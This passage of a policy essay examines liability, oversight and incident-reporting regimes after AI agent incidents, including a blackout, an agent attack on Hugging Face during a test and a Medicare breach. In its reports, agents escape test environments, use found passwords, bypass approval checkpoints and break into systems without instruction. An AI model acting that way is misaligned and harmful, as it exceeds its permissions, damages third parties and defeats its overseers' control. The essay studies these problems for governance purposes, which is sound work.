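The operator is the obvious party to hold responsible for harm by an AI agent, because it sets the agent's permissions and can stop it. In the blackout, the power company would compensate the neighbour's customers and then seek contributions from the contractor and the developer. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was both developer and operator, so it would pay the compensation itself.

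The comparison with oil has limits, because investigators can usually trace a slick to a ship, but a victim may not know who is running an agent. The law could make a cloud provider liable if it fails to identify the customer responsible. The EU's new directive similarly makes distributors liable if they do not identify their supplier or the maker within a month. Small operators would also need insurance. The law would have to protect operators' right to recover money from developers, since developers would have less reason to make safer models if contracts could remove that right.

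Kierans and colleagues explain that US law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available, which speeds up payment but does not limit the damage. They also note that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm caused by a third party if the operator's own security was inadequate. Under a similar rule for AI, an operator with inadequate security would remain liable even if a criminal caused the harm by hiding instructions in a document that the operator's agent read.

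### Who should authorise a particular action

Making the operator pay is easier to justify if the operator also has the final say over what its agent does. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that duties on developers cannot replace this authority. A developer knows its model best, and Wang accepts that developers should be able to block the release of a catastrophically dangerous one. But a developer can't know whether a bank has approved the recipient of a transfer, or who at a hospital may grant emergency access to records. Giving the developer the final say would create what Wang calls "authority without consequence".

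Wang compares public frameworks and finds that NIST, Singapore and Japan mostly place authority with the organisations that use AI, while the EU tends to place it with providers and Canada falls in between. None of them leaves the final decision to developers alone.

The proposal requires a certificate for each important action, with entries at five points. For the command that caused the blackout, they might look like this:

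- **Admissibility:** whether the agent may send commands through the shared gateway at all.
- **Opening the action:** what the agent proposes to do, and to whose equipment.
- **Assumptions:** that the password belongs to the power company and that the neighbour has spare capacity.
- **Approval:** who reviewed the command, and whether the software actually held it until they had approved it.
- **Outcome:** what happened, with enough evidence to reconstruct the event.

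This record would be very useful in court because it would show whether someone approved the command or no one reviewed it. But it works only if the agent's actions must pass through the checkpoint. An agent that found a password and a way around the checkpoint would leave no certificate, although the missing certificate would also be informative.

One objection is that organisations vary widely in competence, so a developer's uniform rules might be safer. Wang replies that developers can set a minimum standard and leave the local decision to the deployer. Wang has less of an answer to the problem of harm to outsiders. Wang gives deployers authority because they bear the consequences, but in the blackout the neighbouring utility's customers lose power. By that reasoning, the neighbouring utility should also have to approve any command to its equipment.

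Wang works at a Canadian company and proposed these certificates in an earlier paper, so the comparison is not neutral. Many deployers may also be unable to use the authority he wants them to have. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

### Criminal law and agents that nobody instructed

Hacking laws usually require intent, and a developer that told its agent to stay inside a test network did not intend a break-in. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, wants to close this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that his planned bill would let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards. Users who knowingly let an agent commit crimes could also face charges.

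For civil claims, Hawley compares AI companies to any manufacturer that has to pay for a faulty product. But the bill he described would make them liable only for designing agents in a "reckless" way. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence and much harder to prove than a product defect, so a victim might do better under existing law.

Australia is considering a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that it would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the break-in, but they would have to show which steps were reasonable, so published standards would matter here too.

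The Medicare breach is unlikely to lead to a prosecution. HeadTopics says the agent broke no existing law, but no court has ruled on the question. The Australian Federal Police said only that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation.

### Official inquiries so far

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when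 agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone.

The FTC must prove that a practice was deceptive or unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. An attack on Hugging Face or a government website does not fit that definition well, because the direct victims were organisations. It may be easier to show that a company misled customers about its safety. Even then, the FTC usually cannot fine a first offender under its general powers. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company later breaches it.

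California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He claims the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. The suit, brought under the state's unfair competition law, asks the court to make OpenAI pay and to ban the practices in question. A few days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development.

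Two days after Bonta sued, Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other, unnamed companies over what she called an apparent intrusion of uncontrolled agents into banks. The investigation may not lead to charges. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* also links the subpoenas to a consumer protection suit by eight states, but that suit appears to concern children's safety and mental health, not agents that escape from tests.

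Senator Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, due 1 October, and called it reckless to continue testing after staff had detected the agents' behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). OpenAI does not appear to have published its answers. His subcommittee's hearing on 30 September ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised many more subpoenas. But Lau, Frame and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel because it would take work away from their own committees (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

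The Justice Department created a task force on 13 October and announced it on 5 November. It coordinates criminal and civil cases on AI, recommends priorities and plans guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct. Its stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that commit fraud or other crimes. This list fits misuse of AI better than harm caused by an agent acting without instruction. The National Law Review expects the task force's notification procedure to slow investigations, because prosecutors may have to inform the task force before opening a case and again before bringing charges. The task force also takes over the work of the unit that challenges state AI laws in court. It does not appear to have brought a case over the 2026 incidents.

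Australia has produced the most concrete result. A parliamentary committee wrote to the prime minister on 12 October, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies, and it wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training in Australia. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own rapid review and promised a regulator that can impose significant penalties. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, and OpenAI is not expected to be penalised for the Medicare breach.

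### What a safe harbour does to prevention

A safe harbour lowers the penalty for companies that report incidents. This may bring in more reports, but it may also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. Suppose the penalty for an incident is $10 million and a hidden incident has a 30% chance of being discovered. Hiding it then costs the company $3 million on average, so a company that considers only money will report the incident if reporting costs less than that. With full immunity, the company would report the incident but pay nothing for it, even if it should have prevented it.

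Harsher penalties for concealment avoid much of this trade-off. If the penalty for a hidden incident rises to $30 million, hiding it costs $9 million on average. The regulator could then charge $5 million for a reported incident, and the company would still do better to report it. The company would also have more reason to prevent incidents, since each one would cost $5 million instead of an average of $3 million. Real companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputation, but nobody appears to have measured how much either affects AI developers.

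Similarly, under oil-spill law, a responsible party that fails to report a spill it knows about loses the cap on its liability. Australia also expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, though it has not published the details.

The case for liability relief also depends on who receives it. When the Super Intelligence Force recommended limits on liability in November, Shorouk News described them as an incentive for AI developers, after earlier threats to punish companies with unsafe products. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed, including those that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". That is a good reason to spare a hospital that was hacked despite sensible precautions, but a poor reason to spare the developer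 whose agent did the hacking. In either case, agencies could reduce fines without removing victims' right to compensation.

### Who holds governments to account

Governments mostly examine their own role in incidents themselves. Services Australia left a flaw open in the Medicare portal and did not notice the intrusion. Bot Mutiny reports that the prime minister's department then ran the rapid review with several agencies, including Services Australia. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, apparently for national security reasons. The deputy prime minister said the review showed that Australia's cyber agencies were among the best in the world, but the public cannot check this.

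Outside scrutiny came from parliament and the national auditor. The emails revealing the government's own delays became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had warned about Services Australia two years before the breach. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that the auditor found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". The agency agreed to ten recommendations, according to the ANAO, but the auditor can't force it to carry them out.

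In the United States, GAO, inspectors general and congressional committees do similar work. Ferguson is in an awkward position because he runs the FTC's investigation of the developers and also belongs to the Super Intelligence Force, which is asking agencies for leniency. AISI was itself the operator in the July test runs, and no outside inquiry into its conduct appears to have been published.

Suing a government is possible but difficult. US law lets people claim compensation for careless acts by federal employees, but it excludes decisions that involve policy judgement. If CAISI had received a warning about the power company's model and decided not to pass it on, the neighbour's customers would probably have no claim against the government.

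## Do clearly stated roles solve the coordination problem?

Stating roles clearly takes little effort and can solve coordination problems, in which everyone wants a task done but nobody knows whose job it is. It does much less to solve incentive problems, in which the party with the job would rather not do it, and can even make them worse.

The Medicare breach probably involved both, because OpenAI waited about four weeks to send its email, and officials then had to work out who else needed to know.

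### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game that separates the two problems. Suppose several organisations know that an agent has misbehaved, and one report to a public authority would be enough to get the fault fixed everywhere. The fix is worth 10 to each organisation. One that reports loses 2 in staff time and embarrassment, so it ends up with 8. One that stays silent gets 10 if another reports and nothing if nobody does. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values for AI companies.

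If the organisations can't agree on who will report, game theory's usual solution is that each stays silent with the probability q that makes silence and reporting equally valuable on average. With n organisations, silence is worth 10 × (1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average, because qⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the others stay silent. Setting this equal to 8, the value of reporting, gives qⁿ⁻¹ = 2/10. The chance that nobody reports is then qⁿ = (2/10)^(n/(n−1)).

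| Organisations that know | Chance that each one reports | Chance that nobody reports | Chance of two or more reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 51% |

As more organisations know about a fault, it becomes more likely that none of them will report it. Duplicate reports are still common, so the authority may receive two reports of one fault and none of another.

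Naming one organisation as the reporter reduces the chance that nobody reports to zero. That organisation gets 8 by reporting and nothing by staying silent, because the others now rely on it. The others get 10 each. Without a named reporter, each organisation would average 8, so nobody loses from the arrangement and nobody has to enforce it. A clause in a contract or a page in a sector plan might be enough to assign the role.

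Suppose the named reporter is the company whose agent misbehaved. It has already repaired its own systems, so a report is worth only 1 to it and still costs 2. The company loses 1 by reporting, so it will stay silent unless the expected penalty for silence is more than 1. If an authority would discover only 10% of unreported incidents, the fine has to exceed 10.

Assigning the reporting role to a reluctant company could be worse than assigning it to nobody. With no one assigned, five organisations that each value the report at 10 would produce at least one report 87% of the time. If all five instead rely on a reluctant sixth, nobody reports. Developers were in roughly the sixth organisation's position in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were the obvious reporters because they held the logs of their own tests, but they also had the most to lose from publicity.

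People coordinate somewhat better than the theory predicts. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) ran a version of the game with 252 students in Zurich. One player could take 50 units of money from each of the others, and any victim could pay 25 to recover everybody's loss. When the number of victims rose from two to five, the share of victims who paid fell from 47% to 24%. But at least one victim paid about as often in both cases, whereas the theory predicted a drop from 75% to 58%.

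*The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect* (2021) reports another experiment, in which people in need got help sooner and more often in larger groups. The paper explains this by assuming that some bystanders are altruistic. Companies may be less generous than experimental subjects, particularly when lawyers advise them, so the percentages in the table could be too high or too low.

The Zurich groups did better when acting cost one victim 25 and the others 35. Without discussing it, they mostly left the job to the person with the lowest cost. Przepiorka and Diekmann note that appointing a leader also solves the game, but only if the group accepts the appointment as legitimate. A regulator could appoint a leader in its own sector. It is less clear who could appoint one for a Californian developer, a cloud provider and two utilities that answer to different authorities.

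### Mengesha's case for sharing response plans

Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on preventing harm but neglect how organisations should coordinate when prevention fails. Some failures are certain. Safeguards that stop 99% of 500 dangerous events a year, for example, would still let five through. Without joint plans, the companies and agencies involved would have their most important discussions for the first time during a crisis.

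Mengesha explains the neglect by treating preparedness as a public good. A company that slows its development or keeps staff on standby bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit, so each company has a reason to let others pay. Managers also value vagueness, because a published trigger for action limits their freedom and weakens their negotiating position with regulators and competitors. Setting the trigger is also risky, because false alarms erode trust if it is too sensitive, and harm builds up unnoticed if it is not sensitive enough.

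Uncertainty also makes coordination harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they don't know exactly where the danger threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even though they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Each player holds back because they doubt the others will contribute enough.

Three older fields offer models. In nuclear safety, an international scale for rating events gives everyone the same vocabulary, so nobody has to argue about terms during an emergency. In public health, the International Health Regulations require countries to notify others of certain threats within a fixed time. For critical infrastructure, the United States assigns a lead agency to each sector.

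The infrastructure comparison is the least encouraging, because several of those lead agencies still don't know how far companies follow their guidance. Mengesha concedes that the health regulations have a similar problem, since countries' ability to act lags behind their promises. AI also differs from all three fields because its harms cross categories, incidents may leave little time to respond, and governments would have to build the arrangements before a disaster instead of learning from several.

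Mengesha also says that developers' frameworks contain firm commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. That fairly describes Anthropic's earlier policy, but not the one in force since February 2026. The change strengthens the argument for planning a response, because developers now promise less prevention than Mengesha assumes.

### The registry of if-then plans

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a library of scenarios chosen by an independent technical panel with rotating members. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps and conflicts.

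For the power company's blackout, the first filings might look like this:

| Filer | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Power company | Its agent sends a command outside the company's own network | Stop the agent within five minutes and call the neighbour's control room |
| Developer | Two customers report similar behaviour within a week | Test the model and warn every customer that runs a power network |
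| Cloud provider | A customer reports an agent out of control | Suspend the account and delete its virtual machines |
| CISA | A developer confirms a fault in its model | Warn all utilities |

The plans fail together, although each looks sensible by itself. The power company never tells the developer, so neither the developer's trigger nor CISA's ever occurs. The cloud provider would also delete evidence the developer needs. An ordinary list of roles could easily miss both faults, because every party has a role and would perform it correctly. Finding such faults is the best reason to try the registry.

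The registry is much less certain to overcome reluctance. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if their declared trigger occurs and they do nothing. But that would encourage a company to declare a trigger so extreme that it never occurs, unless the reviewers can reject it. Mengesha's minimum version includes only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, with no bonds. It would address the coordination problem and leave the incentive problem for later.

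Nobody has tried the registry, so the case for it rests on analogy. Mengesha acknowledges that companies could file impressive plans that they have neither the staff nor the intention to carry out, and that officials may mistake a full set of filings for readiness. The scenarios may also be too narrow or too broad, Mengesha adds, and companies or agencies could influence the choice of scenarios to suit themselves.

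Plans could also reveal weaknesses. An attacker who knew the threshold at which a utility disconnects its agent could stay just below it, or deliberately exceed it to force a shutdown. Mengesha would publish the scenarios and restrict access to the plans, which is sensible, but a single archive of every company's emergency plans would attract attackers. Companies may also keep their plans vague for fear of lawsuits, as they can with other commitments, writing "promptly" instead of "within five minutes".

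A small trial could answer part of this question. An authority could run the same exercise with several groups of companies, let the companies in half the groups read one another's plans beforehand, and compare how long each group takes to warn everyone affected.

### What studies of emergency workers found

Emergency services have far more experience with assigned roles. On 22 July 2011, a terrorist killed 77 people in Norway with a bomb in Oslo and a shooting at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. *Emergency Preparedness and Role Clarity among Rescue Workers during the Terror Attacks* (Pedersen, Gjerland and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 859 hospital staff, 252 police officers and 102 firefighters who had taken part in the response. On a scale from 1 to 5, firefighters rated their knowledge of their own role at 4.2 on average, hospital staff at 4.1 and police at 3.9.

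Experience had the clearest connection with these ratings. Workers with more than five years in their organisation had 3.5 times the odds of reporting a clear role compared with those in their first year, after adjustment for other factors. Workers who had trained in simulations had 1.6 times the odds of those who had not. Previous disaster drills were also associated with clearer roles before adjustment, but not after.

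The police officers' answers are the most relevant to AI. They knew their roles nearly as well as the others did, but they rated their resources at 2.8, compared with 4.1 among hospital staff. They also reported more obstruction and less control. An AI company could similarly appoint an incident officer who understands the job but has no authority to stop a test.

This survey can't prove that clear roles lead to a better response. Workers answered about ten months afterwards, on average, and people who think an operation succeeded may remember it as better organised than it was. All the workers belonged to organisations with emergency plans, so there was no comparison group without one. About half of the hospital staff and police did not return the questionnaire. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a review that found little evidence that disaster training improves knowledge and skills in a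 real response.

In two smaller studies, people did not always take up the roles they were given. In *Psychological first aid in a cross-border medical emergency drill*, four psychologists understood their separate roles, but three began by doing overlapping work and took up their own roles only after the fourth prompted them. Nobody had briefed the liaison officer from the emergency coordination team on the psychologists' procedures. *Operational enablers and barriers in hospital incident command* examined a table-top exercise at one university hospital. Participants valued clear roles, and one thought it extremely important that people wore their names and functions on their jackets, but staff often kept doing their everyday jobs instead of taking up their crisis roles.

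These results suggest that organisations need to write down their roles and rehearse them with the outsiders they will depend on. A developer's incident team may work well together but still be unprepared for a call from a utility's control room.

However, emergency services are probably an easy case. *Information sharing in interteam responses to disaster* explains that British police, fire and ambulance services have their own aims but share the overall goal of saving lives. After the blackout, by contrast, the developer, the cloud provider and the power company might each be preparing to blame the others. The study provides little evidence about how to make a reluctant company report, because it covers people who mostly want to help one another.

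### Whether fixed roles make people do less

Written roles may also lead people to do only what is written. Suppose the cloud provider's listed duty is to keep its customers' systems apart, and an engineer there notices an agent trying hundreds of passwords on another company's gateway. An engineer who might have called someone if there were no list might instead check it, see that watching the agent is the power company's job, and go back to work.

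The Zurich experiment gives this worry some support. When one victim could act at a lower cost than the others, the others almost always left the job to that person. That person acted 88% of the time in groups of two but only 73% in groups of five, so the larger groups often relied on someone who did nothing. With practice, the rate in larger groups rose to 84% by the last five of the 15 rounds. These groups still recovered their money more often than groups without an obvious volunteer, so the others' passivity did less harm than confusion about who should act.

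Clearly stated roles are harder to rely on in an unexpected event, because the plan may name the wrong party. Pedersen and colleagues write that emergency workers have to balance standard procedures with improvisation and professional judgement. The White House improvised sensibly after the Colonial Pipeline attack by putting the Department of Energy in charge.

A named backup can reduce the danger, but less so if each party relaxes because the other is there, as with the problem of many hands. The backup also needs to know exactly when to take over. Fire brigades may manage traffic at a road accident if the police are absent, which *Safety outcomes for incident responders operating on high speed roads* gives as an example of how shared tasks blur expectations. A rule that the neighbour reports if it has not seen the power company's report within 24 hours would be harder to misread.

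A plan should also let anyone raise an alarm, even if someone else has the duty to do so. An authority can discard a duplicate report in minutes, which is better than missing the only one.

### Federal standards with government examiners

In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards. They welcomed developers' recent promises of transparency but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Americans for Responsible Innovation then set out a fuller scheme in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Jay Clayton's task force was still working out the government's relationship with developers when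 the scheme appeared.

The scheme applies to developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would still write their own safety frameworks, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for those frameworks. Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private firms could eventually take over some of the compliance checks, but they could never take over judging whether a framework is good enough. Developers would pay these firms through a fund that the regulator runs. This is an improvement on the White House Accord, under which each company hires its own auditor.

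This proposal deals mainly with the incentive problem. Permanent examiners, like those who supervise the largest banks, would make concealment harder. In the earlier illustration, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 50% would cut the necessary fine from more than 10 to more than 2. Developers would also have to report incidents promptly, file quarterly accounts of how far they have automated AI research, and update those accounts within four business days of a material change. The group would not punish a developer just for disclosing something truthfully, but a developer that passed an examination could still be sued.

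In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or use immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its June suspension of Anthropic's models to a judge within days.

Other proposals define this power differently. The Frontier Act, introduced in the House in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. Only federal judges in Washington could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and only for an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion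 in damage, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which cites a Politico report. The blackout would fall far below these thresholds.

The main cost of the group's scheme is a permanent staff of skilled, well-paid examiners. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a draft House bill would authorise $100 million a year for the testing centre from 2027 to 2029, and the examiners would probably cost extra. Developers would bear fees, paperwork and some delay. Examiners can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank correct them quickly enough.

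### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would make the testing centre the main federal institution for frontier AI. Once the centre had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. The centre could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the centre's findings and its own response. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

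The blueprint is strongest on coordination. One institution would develop the tests, certify outside assessors and bring in experts from other agencies, and one federal law would replace state laws on the same risks. The blueprint would also create some incentives through yearly independent audits, whistleblower protections and "enforceable consequences" for companies that fail to meet their duties, though OpenAI does not specify the penalties.

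The deadline rule is the weakest part. It reasonably prevents a slow agency from blocking a product by doing nothing, but it also subjects developers to less scrutiny when the centre is short of money. OpenAI asks Congress to fund the centre properly first. If Congress passed the law but underfunded the centre, developers could simply wait out the deadline without being properly evaluated.

The incident-reporting duty also covers "deployed models". About six weeks after OpenAI wrote this, its agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The agents mostly used an unreleased model, so on a natural reading the duty would not have covered most of the attack. The blueprint calls for public money for staff and secure computers, and for Congress to override state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation would instead let states go beyond the federal minimum.

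### A classified threat centre

Hersman wants an AI Threat Fusion Center, where developers and security agencies could exchange secret information. Agencies know which hostile groups are seeking weapons, but developers need that knowledge to design filters and tests. Developers can see suspicious requests to their models that agencies cannot see. Existing bodies lack the legal powers, secure systems and sufficiently cleared staff to combine both kinds of information.

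She prioritizes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats because companies and government already have better channels for handling cyberattacks. Frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a 2025 benchmark, though she points out that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

The centre would address a coordination problem in which both sides want to stop an attack but neither has all the information. It could also ease the incentive problem a little without any fine. If useful intelligence in return raised the value of a report from 1 to 3 for the reluctant company, the company would gain more than the 2 it would lose by reporting. But intelligence about terrorists does little to make up for admitting that the company's own agent broke into a hospital, and Hersman designed the centre to deal with misuse by hostile people, not control incidents.

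Secure buildings, clearances and specialist staff are expensive. Because the centre would work in secret, the public could not tell whether it had prevented an attack or ignored a warning, and companies that work closely with intelligence agencies may become harder to criticise.

| Proposal | Effect on coordination | Effect on incentives | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Moderate: it divides tasks among the regulator, developers and private examiners | Strong, if Congress provides the money and penalties | Permanent examiners, fees and delays for developers |
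| OpenAI | Strong: one federal institution and one set of rules | Limited, because the developer decides on release and penalties are unspecified | A larger testing centre, and the loss of some state laws |
| Hersman | Strong for hostile misuse, weak for control incidents | Slight, through useful intelligence in return | Secure facilities, cleared staff and less public scrutiny |

All three proposals focus on developers and federal agencies, so they would do little to ensure that the power company in the blackout case tells the developer it has replaced a password. The developer could require such reports in its contracts and encourage them by promising to investigate quickly and share what it learns. If some utilities still didn't report, an electricity regulator would have to require them to do so and check the logs.
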